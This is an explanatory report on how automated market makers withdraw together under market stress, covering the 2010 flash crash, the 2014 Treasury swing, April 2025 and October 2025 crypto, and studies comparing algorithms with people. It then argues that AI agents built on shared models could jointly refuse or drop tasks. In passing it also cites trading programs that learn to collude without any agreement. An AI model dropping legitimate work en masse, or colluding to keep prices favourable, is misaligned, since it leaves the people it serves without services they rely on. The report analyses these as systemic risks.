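# Correlated withdrawal by automated agents under stress as a model of systemic AI failure

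## Market makers, order books and the argument from markets to AI agents

Correlated withdrawal happens when many agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, stop supplying a service at about the same time without having agreed to. The best-documented cases come from financial markets, where programs that stand ready to buy and sell have several times stopped together under stress (unusually large price moves, one-sided demand or doubtful information). The best known is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by around 9% and then rebounded. Central bankers and AI researchers now ask whether AI could fail in a similar way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, uses the flash crash as a case study.

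### How an order book works

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. More than half of the world's financial markets match trades through one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader who can wait posts a limit order, which names a price and stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the orders already in the book.

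The bid is the highest standing offer to buy, and the ask is the lowest standing offer to sell. The spread is the ask minus the bid. If the bid is $99.99 and the ask is $100.01, the spread is two cents, and anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it back loses two cents. Depth is the quantity on offer at or near the current price. Liquidity is a broader term for how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far.

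A market maker is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Weaver's review for the British government, *Minimum obligations of market makers*, compares the job to a grocer's. Farmers and shoppers rarely turn up at the same moment, so the grocer buys from farmers and sells to shoppers later. When a market maker buys shares, the price may fall before it sells them, and the person selling to it may know something that it does not.

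Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 shares at every cent from $99.99 down, and nobody else is bidding. An order arrives to sell 2,000 shares at whatever price the book offers. It fills the highest bids first, then lower ones.

| Makers present | Shares bid for at each cent | Price of the last share sold | Shares each maker ends up buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1,000 | $99.98 | 200 |
| Two | 200 | $99.90 | 1,000 |
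| One | 100 | $99.80 | 2,000 |

The seller's order is the same in every row, and only the number of makers changes. The last share sells at $100.00 minus 20 cents divided by the number of makers, so early departures cost the seller very little. If five of the ten makers leave, the last share sells at $99.96, two cents lower than before. When only two makers remain and one of them leaves, the price drops by ten cents. Each departure also leaves the remaining makers with more shares to buy, and the last maker has to buy ten times as many as it would have if all ten had stayed.

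Real makers do not bid at every price down to zero. Suppose each maker's bids stop after ten price levels, at $99.90. Two makers can still just fill the 2,000-share order. A single maker would buy 1,000 shares and have no bids left, so the seller could not sell the other 1,000 even at a poor price.

### Why programs do the quoting, and which of them may leave

People used to do this work by hand, on trading floors and over the telephone. In the early 2000s, a market order on the New York Stock Exchange could still take more than ten seconds to fill (Poser, *Market Makers in Financial Markets*). Firms trading their own money through algorithms have since overtaken the old floor specialists and telephone dealers in American shares (Mahoney and Rauterberg, *The Regulation of Trading Markets*). The market for US government debt changed in the same way. *U.S. Treasury Market Functioning from the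 GFC to the Pandemic* (Adrian, Fleming and Nikolaou, 2025) cites official figures from 2015 for trading in the newest ten-year note on the electronic platforms that dealers use among themselves. Firms trading their own money, many of them using fast automated strategies, accounted for 56% of the volume, and bank-owned dealers for 35%.

Speed is one reason for the change. A maker that is slow to revise its price after news breaks will trade at the old price with someone who has already read the news. Poser, who works for the exchange, summarizes the maker's task as S = f(I, V, M, N), where the spread S that a maker quotes depends on its own inventory I, net supply and demand in the market V, the momentum of the price M and the news N. Only the inventory is private to the maker. A program can recompute the spread thousands of times while a person reads a headline. Cost is another reason. Weaver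 cites an estimate that high-frequency traders, the fastest of the automated firms, earned about a seventh as much per dollar traded as traditional makers had, so they could offer the public narrower spreads and still make money.

Most of these firms have no duty to quote prices. *Correlated Portfolio Inventory Risk of Liquidity Providers*, by Kozhan, Raman and Yadav, calls them voluntary liquidity providers, because they quote when it is profitable and can stop when it is not. This freedom predates automation. Weaver notes that human market makers in earlier centuries also withdrew when prices became too volatile and returned when prices settled. Over time, exchanges responded by attaching duties to the role.

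A designated market maker has an agreement with an exchange to keep quoting. *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape*, by Benos and Wetherilt, lists the usual terms: to quote for a fixed part of the day, to keep the spread below a maximum, to honour each quote for a minimum number of shares, and to avoid large jumps in price. Avoiding jumps can be expensive. If a share is about to fall from £4.00 to £3.85 and prices move in steps of five pence, the maker must buy some shares at £3.95 and more at £3.90 on the way down, knowing that it will probably lose on both. Exchanges compensate makers with fee waivers, stipends or a privileged place in the market. Benos and Wetherilt describe the arrangement as insurance, in which the maker collects premiums in good times and pays claims in bad ones.

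Market makers' obligations to quote leave gaps. When Benos and Wetherilt wrote in 2012, a designated market maker on the London Stock Exchange's main order book had to quote for 90% of the day and could choose when to be absent for the other 10%, which was long enough to sit out a ten-minute crash. American exchanges also have a looser category, the registered market maker, which as Poser explains need only bid for and offer 100 shares within 8% to 30% of the best price in the market. If the best price is $100, a registered market maker can meet its obligation with a bid of $92 under the strictest limit or $70 under the loosest, and neither bid helps someone trying to sell at $99.

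Market makers' duties do seem to change their behaviour where they bind. In *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2017) compared otherwise similar shares on the New York Stock Exchange that came under stricter or laxer terms because of a break in the rules. They found more depth and narrower spreads under the stricter terms. Anand and Venkataraman compared voluntary and designated market makers on the Toronto Stock Exchange. The voluntary makers stayed active when prices were volatile, which counts against the idea that they withdraw at any disturbance. They left when volume was low or when orders came mostly from one side, the conditions in which a maker gets stuck with shares it cannot sell. The designated makers stayed, earned less and put up more capital.

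### What counts as correlated withdrawal

Withdrawal can be partial or complete. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported from the official inquiry that some traders had widened their spreads, others had reduced what they offered, and some had stopped bidding altogether. All three responses fit the definition because they thin the book near the current price. For a seller who wants a price near $99.99, a maker that lowers its bid from there to $70 has effectively withdrawn.

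Correlated withdrawal is most often confused with mass selling, since the price falls in both cases. Sellers use up liquidity, whereas makers who withdraw remove it before anyone can use it. The example above separates the two effects. With one maker left, a 2,000-share order pushes the price to $99.80; with all ten present, it would take a 20,000-share order to do the same. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models mass selling by private investors who sell at the same time because they take advice from AI agents built on the same few models. In an actual crash, withdrawal and mass selling usually happen together, and a price chart alone cannot show how much of the fall came from each.

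A technical outage also leaves many users without a service at once. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech by a Bank of England official, gives the example of the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update disrupted its customers' operations in 2024. Unlike a machine in an outage, a program that withdraws is working and following its rule, often one written to protect the firm. Engineers can repair an outage, but a withdrawal will happen again at the next shock unless someone changes the rule or the incentive behind it. Both can happen together, as when a fault in a data feed leads twenty firms' programs to stop quoting as a precaution.

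Correlated withdrawal differs from collusion in what the agents do. Colluders stay in the market and keep its terms in their own favour, while agents that withdraw give up the business, at least for a while. The lack of an agreement is not enough to tell the two apart. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises work by Dou and colleagues, who found that trading programs which learn by trial and error can settle into collusive profits with no agreement, communication or intent. An agreed walkout also falls outside the definition, because it is planned. *One strike and they’re out*, an article on Risk.net, describes trading firms threatening to pull out of the US government debt market in protest at a plan to make them register with the regulator. They would have left together, but the exit would have been planned and announced, and regulators could have negotiated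 with the people behind it.

The failure or departure of a single firm is usually less serious than correlated withdrawal, in which the firms that could replace it leave too. When only one firm leaves, others are available and the exchange has time to make arrangements. InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* reported that LaBranche, which had been the largest specialist firm on the New York exchange in 2008, left the business a month before the high-frequency firm Getco bought the right to oversee trading in 350 stocks there.

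### Systematic and systemic

A risk is systematic when all the agents share it, so that adding more agents does not average it away. Suppose each of the ten makers is absent for one minute in every hundred. If their absences are independent, all ten are missing together in one minute out of 10<sup>20</sup>, which is effectively never. If a single cause drives every absence, all ten are missing together in one minute out of a hundred. The average number of absent makers and each maker's own record are the same in both cases, so inspecting the makers one at a time would not show which kind of market they were in.

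A risk is systemic when it threatens the working of the whole system. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for widespread instability that comes from correlated behaviour and impairs normal functioning. A risk can be systematic, meaning that it has a shared cause, without being systemic. If every market maker in one small company's shares widens its spread for a minute after bad news, the harm is trivial. The reverse is also possible, as when one institution on which everybody depends fails by itself. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers risks that are both. It argues that financial stability rests on the premise that distress is mostly specific to one institution, so that the rest can absorb it, and that this premise fails when many decision-makers depend on the same underlying technology.

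### The argument in five premises

The argument concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once and many firms then use as the base for different products. An AI agent is a system, here usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A few foundation models may therefore underlie a very large number of agents, even if users see those agents as unrelated.

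The argument from markets to AI agents runs as follows.

1. Automated suppliers of liquidity leave markets together under stress, or cut what they offer so far that the effect is much the same.
2. Shared triggers and feedback cause this. Many programs react to the same signal, each by its own rule, and every exit worsens the conditions that the remaining programs monitor.
3. AI agents are at least as alike as those trading programs, because they share models, training or information.
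4. Under stress, that likeness produces joint exit or joint error.
5. The same can happen where AI agents supply services other than trading, and it does serious harm where nobody can replace them in time.

In the fourth premise, joint exit means that agents stop, refuse a task or hand it back to a person who is not ready for it. Joint error means that the agents carry on and all make the same mistake. Only joint exit is withdrawal as defined above, but the two share an underlying cause, and policymakers tend to mention them together. The IMF warned in October 2024 that AI trading models might all respond similarly to a shock, or might shut down when something unforeseen happened. Breeden made a similar point about agents that respond alike to the same triggers, but noted that trading firms in mid-2026 still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

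The fifth premise extends the argument beyond finance. Nagaraj and Lee apply their mathematics to fleets of agents that write software and to fleets that sort patients by urgency. Ross and colleagues tested their ideas only in a simulated market and leave other fields as an open question. The key phrase in this premise is "in time", which means before the users of a service can no longer wait. How long they can wait and how long a substitute takes to arrive both vary greatly between services.

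The first two premises describe a precedent in markets and explain how it came about. Someone who rejected both could still accept the other three on direct evidence about AI agents. The third premise needs separate support even if the first two are accepted, because the record of trading programs does not show how similar two language models are.

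## Occasions when automated market makers left together

Because an offer stays in the order book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it, over any short period:

depth at the end = depth at the start + new offers − offers filled − offers cancelled

Consumed liquidity appears as filled offers, and withdrawn liquidity as cancellations or a lack of new offers, since a maker that stops replacing its filled offers has also withdrawn. The new offers often distinguish the two, because automated makers in a busy market replace their offers continually, so a large sale normally empties part of the book only for a moment. If the book stays thin for minutes or days afterwards, the makers have stopped refilling it, or the risk limits they set for their programs have stopped them.

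A chart of depth shows only the totals at the start and the end. To tell how much depth trades consumed and how much traders withdrew, an investigator also needs records of fills and cancellations, preferably with each trader's identity. Official investigators had most of this information for the October 2014 disturbance in US government debt, and less complete records for the May 2010 flash crash. The public evidence on S&P 500 futures in April 2025 and on the crypto crash of October 2025 consists mainly of depth figures.

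### Index futures and shares, 6 May 2010

The flash crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract then represented about $50,000 of shares. The E-mini trades only on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago, where no market maker was required to quote prices for it. Two regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their staffs' publications, from preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 to the full account on 30 September.

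At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and took no account of price or time. It therefore sold faster when other traders passed contracts to one another more often. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that, in their early findings, regulators highlighted one firm that executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

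Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reported in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) how many contracts buyers were bidding for, across all prices, as the day went on.

| New York time | Contracts bid for | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 | |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 | The large sale has not yet begun |
| 2:40 | 15,000 | The large sale is eight minutes old |
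| About 2:45 | About 1,000 | The price has dropped 5% in five minutes, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |

More than half of the bids had gone before the large order arrived, so the order cannot have caused that part of the decline. It also did not simply use up the remaining bids. The program executing it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. If it kept to its 9% target, roughly 390,000 contracts changed hands in those thirteen minutes, about eight times as many as buyers had been bidding for at the start, so new bids must have kept arriving. The book emptied because sales and cancellations removed bids faster than buyers added them.

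Traders who watched only the best prices would have seen little of this, because the missing bids were further down the order book. Berman reported that depth within about 0.1% of the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow even as the price fell.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines how much intermediaries could absorb. It sorts more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded regularly, ended the day with a position that averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. The paper labels the sixteen most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, but the High Frequency Traders together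 never held more than about 4,000, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500.

With limits that small, a maker could hold contracts only briefly before selling them. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. According to the regulators' full report, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the last fourteen seconds before the pause and ended up with only about 200 more. The slower makers kept what they had bought until after the pause. Most of the contracts that long-term sellers sold went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time. Their trades carried the selling pressure into the share market.

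The sixteen fast accounts kept trading, and their buying and selling followed price changes in the same way as on the three days before. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. The slower makers' pattern did change, and some of them did not trade at all that day. These findings come only from completed trades, however, so they would not show whether the fast accounts cancelled many of their bids while they kept trading. For the futures market, the most plausible reading is that heavy selling consumed the bids and that makers with small limits could not replace them.

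In the share market the evidence of withdrawal is much more direct. The trouble there came after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering. SEC teams spent two and a half months interviewing market makers, fast trading firms, brokers and exchanges, including firms that had taken part in many of the worst trades. Firms said they had cut back or stopped because prices were moving too fast and because they were hitting their limits on positions, losses and system capacity. They also worried that the prices on their screens might come from a faulty feed and be unusable, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were real.

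The New York Stock Exchange had been halting automatic trading in some shares, other exchanges had stopped sending orders to one venue, and the public price feed was running late. Firms that had pulled back generally said that none of these problems had prevented them from trading, though the interviewers had expected to hear about technical obstacles. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, much as usual, but their activity fell considerably after 2:45.

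Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some of them at a penny or less. Such prices come from stub quotes, placeholder bids that a market maker posts to satisfy a duty to quote and never expects anyone to accept. Even shares of Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in America, were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 of them changed hands. Berman was struck that there were not enough buyers in the whole market to take $25 million of the company's shares at a 23% discount. The shares rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes, and by 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier prices.

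### US government debt, 15 October 2014

On 15 October 2014, prices in the market for US government debt rose sharply and then fell back, so the market was short of offers to sell. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, reconstructed the morning from order and trade records that identified the participants. Agency staff compared that day with 16 others, four of them volatile.

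Traders follow these bonds by their yield, the annual return to a buyer, which falls when the price rises. At 8:30 a.m. the government released retail sales figures that were slightly weaker than economists had forecast. The yield on the ten-year note fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, compared with a fall of about 0.02 expected from past releases. Depth shrank over the following hour. Then, from 9:33 to 9:39, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% without any news, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. During that quarter of an hour, depth in the ten-year note was about 20% of its average for the time of day.

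A harmless correlated withdrawal also happened the same morning. Depth fell sharply just before 8:30 and recovered immediately after the figures came out. Makers pull back before any scheduled economic release because nobody wants a large offer standing in the book when the number appears. Traders know when the makers will leave and roughly when they will return, so they can plan around it.

An hour later the two main groups of market makers pulled back in different ways. Trading firms that use their own money and run almost entirely on algorithms kept their spreads tight but quoted much smaller quantities. In the futures market the average spread that day was 1.2 price steps, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. Because these firms normally supply most of the depth near the best price, they accounted for most of the decline in depth. Bank-owned dealers, who trade more by hand, quoted much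 wider spreads and for short periods had few or no offers to sell in the market for the bonds themselves. As the price rose in that market, the trading firms' share of the bids and offers at the three best price levels reached 80%, while the dealers' share fell below 15%.

Both groups were trying to limit their risk. A smaller quote caps how much a maker can lose on one trade, and a wider spread makes a trade less likely but earns the maker more if it happens. Some participants went further and switched off their automated quoting systems, trading by hand or by telephone instead.

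Buyers also used up some of the liquidity. At 9:33:45 somebody bought 3,000 ten-year futures contracts, and 22 seconds later somebody bought another 2,100. Orders of this size are common and do not usually move prices far, but the book was already thin when these two arrived, and makers did not fully replace the offers they filled. Staff found no single trade or order that could explain the price swing. They attributed the loss of depth to both the high volume of trading and changes in how the makers quoted.

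Automated market makers withdrew only partially in this episode. Trading continued without gaps at six to ten times the normal volume, and the platforms did not have to cancel any trades. The volume overstates how much liquidity was available to others, since some firms run several algorithms that can end up trading with each other. While the price was rising, trades with the same firm on both sides made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year note, against 5.6% on the comparison days. The automated firms also did not act as a single bloc, since some of their algorithms made markets throughout the episode while others bought into the rise and used up the remaining offers.

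The price stopped rising and began to fall at about 9:39. Futures traders on this exchange see only the ten nearest price levels on each side, and the rise had just brought several large, older sell orders into view. Most of those orders never traded, because the price did not reach them. Depth recovered somewhat soon afterwards but stayed below normal for the rest of the day.

### S&P 500 futures, April 2025

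In April 2025 the order book thinned over several days. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on imports from 90 countries, and by 8 April the S&P 500 had fallen 11.5%, according to *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025), a bulletin from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association. The next day Trump paused the higher tariffs for most countries, and shares rallied.

The often-repeated figure of a 90% loss of depth comes from a trade press article, Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. The figure measures the offers within ten price steps of the market, averaged over 15 minutes. In the last week of March, the E-mini book held about $250 million after the stock market opened and up to $350 million before it closed. On 10 April, it held $40 million of bids and $48 million of offers after the opening, and $45 million of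 bids and $34 million of offers before the close.

Those numbers show a 90% fall only on the most dramatic comparison. If the March amounts describe each side of the book separately, the fall was between 81% and 90%, depending on the side and the time of day. If they describe both sides together, it was about 65% after the opening and 77% before the close. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* gives a more detailed measurement, but CME Group owns the exchange, earns fees from this trading and has an interest in showing that its market held up. It counted only the three best price levels during 15 minutes each morning, and found a fall of 27% in the week of 31 March and a further 68% the week after, or about 77% in total. The DESK's *Eighty percent of liquidity disappeared from long bond future post 2 April* (2025) reported a similar fall for government bonds.

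| Market | Measured by | Offers counted | Fall in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 futures | Global Trading | Within ten price steps | 65% to 90%, depending on the comparison |
| S&P 500 futures | CME Group | Three best price levels, 10:00 to 10:15 a.m. | About 77% |
| 100 largest US shares | Global Trading | Within 0.1% of the best price | About 75% |
| Long-term US government bond futures | The DESK | Within ten price steps | About 80% |

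Depth fell mostly because market makers withdrew. A burst of selling can empty a book for seconds, but it cannot keep the average depth down for two weeks unless makers choose to post less. The timing also suggests that they chose to. Global Trading's daily figures start to drop on 31 March, two days before the announcement, much as depth in government debt drops before a scheduled release. The lowest figures came on 10 April, the day after the rally, so makers were not only responding to falling prices. Their motives can only be inferred. Citadel Securities and Jane Street, two of the largest market makers, declined to comment to Global Trading, and three others did not reply.

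Global Trading overstated the withdrawal when it wrote that liquidity providers had "fled". CME Group recorded almost double the usual volume on 7 April, and each trade needed a standing offer. Makers were posting small offers and replacing them quickly, so the quantity visible at any moment understated how much people could trade.

CME Group prefers to measure what a trade costs. After the share market opened in the week of 17 March, trading $59 million of futures within one second moved the price by about 0.021%, or roughly $12,000. In the week of 7 April, the same amount moved it by 0.054%, or about $32,000. On 16 March 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, a trade little more than half that size had moved the price by 0.1%. Costs recovered faster than depth and were almost back to normal by the week of 21 April.

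The company concludes that makers had rationally raised their price for bearing risk. To test this it used a rule of thumb common among traders:

expected cost = spread + daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

For the week of 7 April, the average order in the test was $55 million, daily volume was about $685 billion, the expected daily price move was 3.096% and the spread was 0.010%. The formula gives 0.010% + 3.096% × √(55 ÷ 684,586), or about 0.038%. The actual cost was 0.048%. Higher volatility explains most of the increase, but about a fifth of the actual cost remains unexplained. Makers might have pulled back further than the risk required, but six weeks of data are not enough to establish that, and CME Group itself says the sample is small. Makers also set the spread used in the formula, and it had more than doubled since March.

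Market makers in effect withdraw if they move their quotes far enough, but in April 2025 they did not move them that far. Sellers could still trade, though they paid more than twice the usual cost.

### Crypto markets, 10 October 2025

The fourth episode, in crypto markets on 10 and 11 October 2025, has the largest claims and the weakest evidence. Crypto trades around the clock on many exchanges, and its market makers generally have no legal duty to quote prices. Many customers trade with borrowed money. When a customer's losses nearly exhaust the collateral, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called a liquidation. If the customer was betting on a rise, the exchange sells at whatever price the order book offers. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions over the two days.

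*The Disappearing Liquidity*, an essay by the pseudonymous commentator yq_acc (2025), argues that market makers coordinated their withdrawal. By its account, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports at 20:00 UTC. Bitcoin began to fall from $122,000, and market makers widened their spreads but stayed. At 20:40, depth in one large token on the exchange Binance started to drop from $1.2 million, and by 21:20 it was $27,000, a fall of 98%. By then Bitcoin had reached $108,000 and some smaller tokens had lost 80%. Makers began to return at 21:35, and within 35 minutes depth across the large exchanges was above 90% of its earlier level.

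yq_acc concludes from this timing that makers coordinated their exit and came back once they could profit. The essay never names the token, and it makes at least one clear error, placing the start of American trading at 21:00 UTC, which was 5 p.m. in New York, an hour after the stock exchange closed. Its evidence for coordination is that several firms left at about the same time, but firms that watch the same prices and have similar loss limits would do that without any agreement. If the firms did agree to leave, the episode would not be an example of correlated withdrawal.

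The essay itself gives reasons for each firm to leave independently. In its illustration, a maker that quotes $1 million of depth might earn $10,000 in normal times and lose up to $500,000 in a crash, and nobody would penalize it for leaving. A firm's risk engine, the software that enforces its limits, can also pull its quotes without any message from a competitor. The market maker LO:TECH said its own risk engine had pulled its quotes.

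Forced selling may instead have consumed the bids. This is easy to believe because one ten-thousandth of the $19 billion is $1.9 million, more than the entire measured depth of the unnamed token before the crash. Depth also reached its lowest point at the same time as prices, in the middle of the worst liquidations. A depth chart would look much the same whether makers cancelled their bids at 21:00 or liquidations filled each new bid as soon as it appeared.

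The two explanations can also reinforce each other through what crypto exchanges call automatic deleveraging. An exchange first tries to close a failing position through the order book. If there are too few bids, it draws on an insurance fund. When the fund runs short, the exchange closes other customers' profitable positions to cover the loss. The exchange Bybit reported closing more than 50,000 bets on falling prices this way, worth $1.1 billion. Many such bets are hedges. If a maker has bought tokens on one exchange and bet against them on another, the second exchange can close the bet and leave the maker holding unhedged tokens as their price collapses. Once exchanges begin to do this, a maker has good reason to stop buying even if its own losses are still small.

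LO:TECH's statement is evidence that at least one market maker withdrew and that a program made the decision. It is unknown how much of the missing depth was withdrawn in the same way. The exchanges' records of cancelled and filled orders could show this, and whether makers left before or after the bids ran out.

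## Whether algorithms withdraw more than people do

Famous crashes are a poor guide to how automated market makers usually behave, because regulators investigate the days when trading broke down and rarely those when prices moved sharply but the market makers kept trading. A crash also doesn't show what people would have done in the programs' place. Several groups of economists have tried to address both problems by comparing many stressful periods with many calm ones, using exchange records that distinguish between types of trader.

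### Crude oil futures, with and without machines

The New York market for crude oil futures suits this comparison because its market makers have never had a duty to quote. In early 2006 they were "locals", members of the exchange who traded face to face in a pit. By early 2011 most trading was electronic. In *Electronic Market Makers, Trader Anonymity and Market Fragility*, Raman, Robe and Yadav (2014) compared 200 locals in the first three months of 2006 with 52 electronic market makers in the same months of 2011. They classed an account as an electronic market maker if it made more than 2,000 trades a day and carried less than 5% of its daily volume overnight.

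A minute counted as stressful if volatility, the spread, or the imbalance between customers' buying and selling had averaged more than two standard deviations above normal over the past hour. (The standard deviation is how far a quantity typically strays from its average.) The table gives the percentage of trading volume in which somebody else accepted a standing order that the makers had posted.

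| Type of stress | Electronic makers, otherwise | Electronic makers, under stress | Locals, otherwise | Locals, under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High volatility | 44.2% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided customer orders | 44.1% | 43.4% | 47.1% | 50.2% |
| Wide spreads | 44.0% | 43.5% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

The electronic makers supplied about 9% less than usual when volatility was high, and 13% less when customer orders were also one-sided. Their response to wide spreads was too small to distinguish from chance. The locals supplied more under all three kinds of stress. During the 2008 financial crisis, the electronic makers cut back by as much as half, but only from mid-October, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Unlike the rest, electronic makers that held their positions for longer traded more readily when volatility rose.

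The result for the locals is based on only 315 high-volatility minutes, a little over five hours of trading. Each minute is classified by volatility over an hour, and neighbouring minutes share most of that hour, so a handful of episodes could account for the whole result.

Raman and colleagues first explained the difference by anonymity. Pit traders who exploit private information get a reputation that hurts them later, so locals could keep dealing with people they knew. On a screen, any order might come from somebody better informed. Their follow-up, *Liquidity Provision Under Stress* (Raman, Robe and Yadav, 2016), tested this explanation by comparing 16 fast machine traders and the locals with "e-locals", exchange members who traded electronically but at human speed. The data covered October 2006 to March 2007, when the pit and the electronic market ran side by side. The machines retreated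 when volatility stayed high. Neither group of people did so to a statistically significant degree, although the e-locals were as anonymous as the machines.

The paper therefore rejected anonymity as the explanation and favoured speed. A fast trader makes money by getting in and out of positions quickly and has no special knowledge of what oil is worth. When prices jump on new information, it risks large losses to earn a tiny spread. A storage shortage in the winter of 2008–09 provided a further test. Tanks were filling up at Cushing, Oklahoma, where sellers of these futures deliver the oil, and people who knew the local stock levels had an advantage that price data could not provide. The fast traders pulled back then too, and their withdrawal cannot have caused a physical shortage of storage.

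The follow-up was also less favorable to the locals. In the first paper, which used the first three months of 2006, they supplied more when customer orders were one-sided. In the second, which used the first six months, they supplied less. Under high volatility, they held steady but no longer clearly supplied more. The oil data therefore give fair support to the claim that people stayed when machines withdrew, but much weaker support to the claim that people supplied more.

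### Two studies of the same Indian exchange

The National Stock Exchange of India marks every order that an algorithm sends, and two studies of its 50 largest stocks reached opposite main conclusions. Raman, Robe and Yadav (2020), in *Man vs. Machine*, divided May 2012 into about 63,000 five-minute intervals, each for one stock. They called an interval extreme if volatility, the spread or the order imbalance was more than twice its standard deviation over the past hour, and 347 intervals met this definition. In those intervals, algorithms' share of trading fell from 37.8% to 29.6%, and their supply of standing orders fell by 21%.

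The length of the stress made a large difference. The paper counts both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade, so in the last two columns the supply from all traders adds up to about 50%.

| How long conditions had been extreme | Intervals | Supply by algorithms, otherwise | Supply by algorithms, under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5,128 | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| 15 minutes | 1,790 | 16.1% | 15.2% |
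| 30 minutes | 960 | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 hour | 347 | 16.1% | 12.7% |

Five minutes of extreme conditions had no visible effect. The economists link the algorithms' later retreat to a loss of useful information. In normal conditions, prices tended to move in the algorithms' favour over the 5 to 60 minutes after they traded, and against people trading by hand. After an hour of stress, this pattern had reversed at all but the shortest horizons. The retreat and the reversal grew together as the stress went on, but the paper does not establish that the algorithms left because their forecasts had failed.

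Nawn and Banerjee (2019), in *Do Proprietary Algorithmic Traders Withdraw Liquidity during Market Stress?*, studied every trading day of 2013. They compared proprietary algorithms, which trade a firm's own money, with agency algorithms, which carry out clients' orders, and with people trading by hand. For each group, they measured the depth offered near the best price minute by minute, rather than completed trades. After a share's price had been volatile, proprietary algorithms offered more depth in that share. They also supplied a larger part of the bids in the minutes when prices fell most steeply. After volatility across the whole market, they offered more depth on one measure and about the same on another. Agency algorithms and people trading by hand did not increase their supply under stress.

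Raman and colleagues' breakdown by account resolves much of the contradiction. The large fall in their data came from the algorithms of the exchange's customers, typically institutions. Supply from these algorithms dropped by 4.6 percentage points, more than five times the drop among similar customers trading by hand. An institution's algorithm usually buys or sells a large holding in small pieces, and it can often wait for a better moment. Members of the exchange are closer to market makers, and their algorithms supplied more in extreme intervals. Both studies therefore find that algorithms working for clients withdraw, while those closer to market making mostly do not.

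The evidence is somewhat mixed. Members' algorithms reduced their share of new orders more than members trading by hand did, although the algorithms' completed trades held up. Nawn and Banerjee also found no evidence that people supplied liquidity more steadily. They suggest that slower traders withdraw because they fear trading against faster ones.

The difference in duration may explain more of the gap, since one study covered volatile minutes and the other mostly volatile hours. Banerjee and Nawn (2024), in *Proprietary algorithmic traders and liquidity supply during the pandemic*, found that proprietary algorithms did supply less liquidity during the several-day market decline at the start of COVID-19. They traded more often by accepting other traders' offers, traded less often against the direction of the market, and accounted for less of the depth in the order book. Because the decline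 was both long and market-wide, the study cannot show which of these caused the algorithms to withdraw.

### One share or many

Whether fast traders withdraw may depend on how many shares are moving at once. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined the most violent short price moves, identified mainly as the largest 0.1% of a share's ten-second price changes. On average, high-frequency traders absorbed the imbalance that slower traders had created, but they did so only when a single share was moving. When several moved at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. According to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, an earlier version of the study used NASDAQ trading from 2008 and 2009 and found that fast traders normally took more liquidity than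 they supplied but did the reverse during price jumps.

The same division appears among makers with a contract to quote. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, used order records for 37 large French shares in 2013. They looked for steep one-way falls with a statistic that compares the price's trend with its volatility:

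T = √(h ÷ K) × (estimated trend ÷ estimated volatility)

Here h is the length of the time window and K is a constant that depends on how the estimate weights recent trades. In an ordinary market, T is usually between −2 and 2. The economists counted a fall when T dropped below about −4.9, which excludes prices that fluctuate without a clear trend. They found 148 falls, averaging 1.35% over nine and a half minutes.

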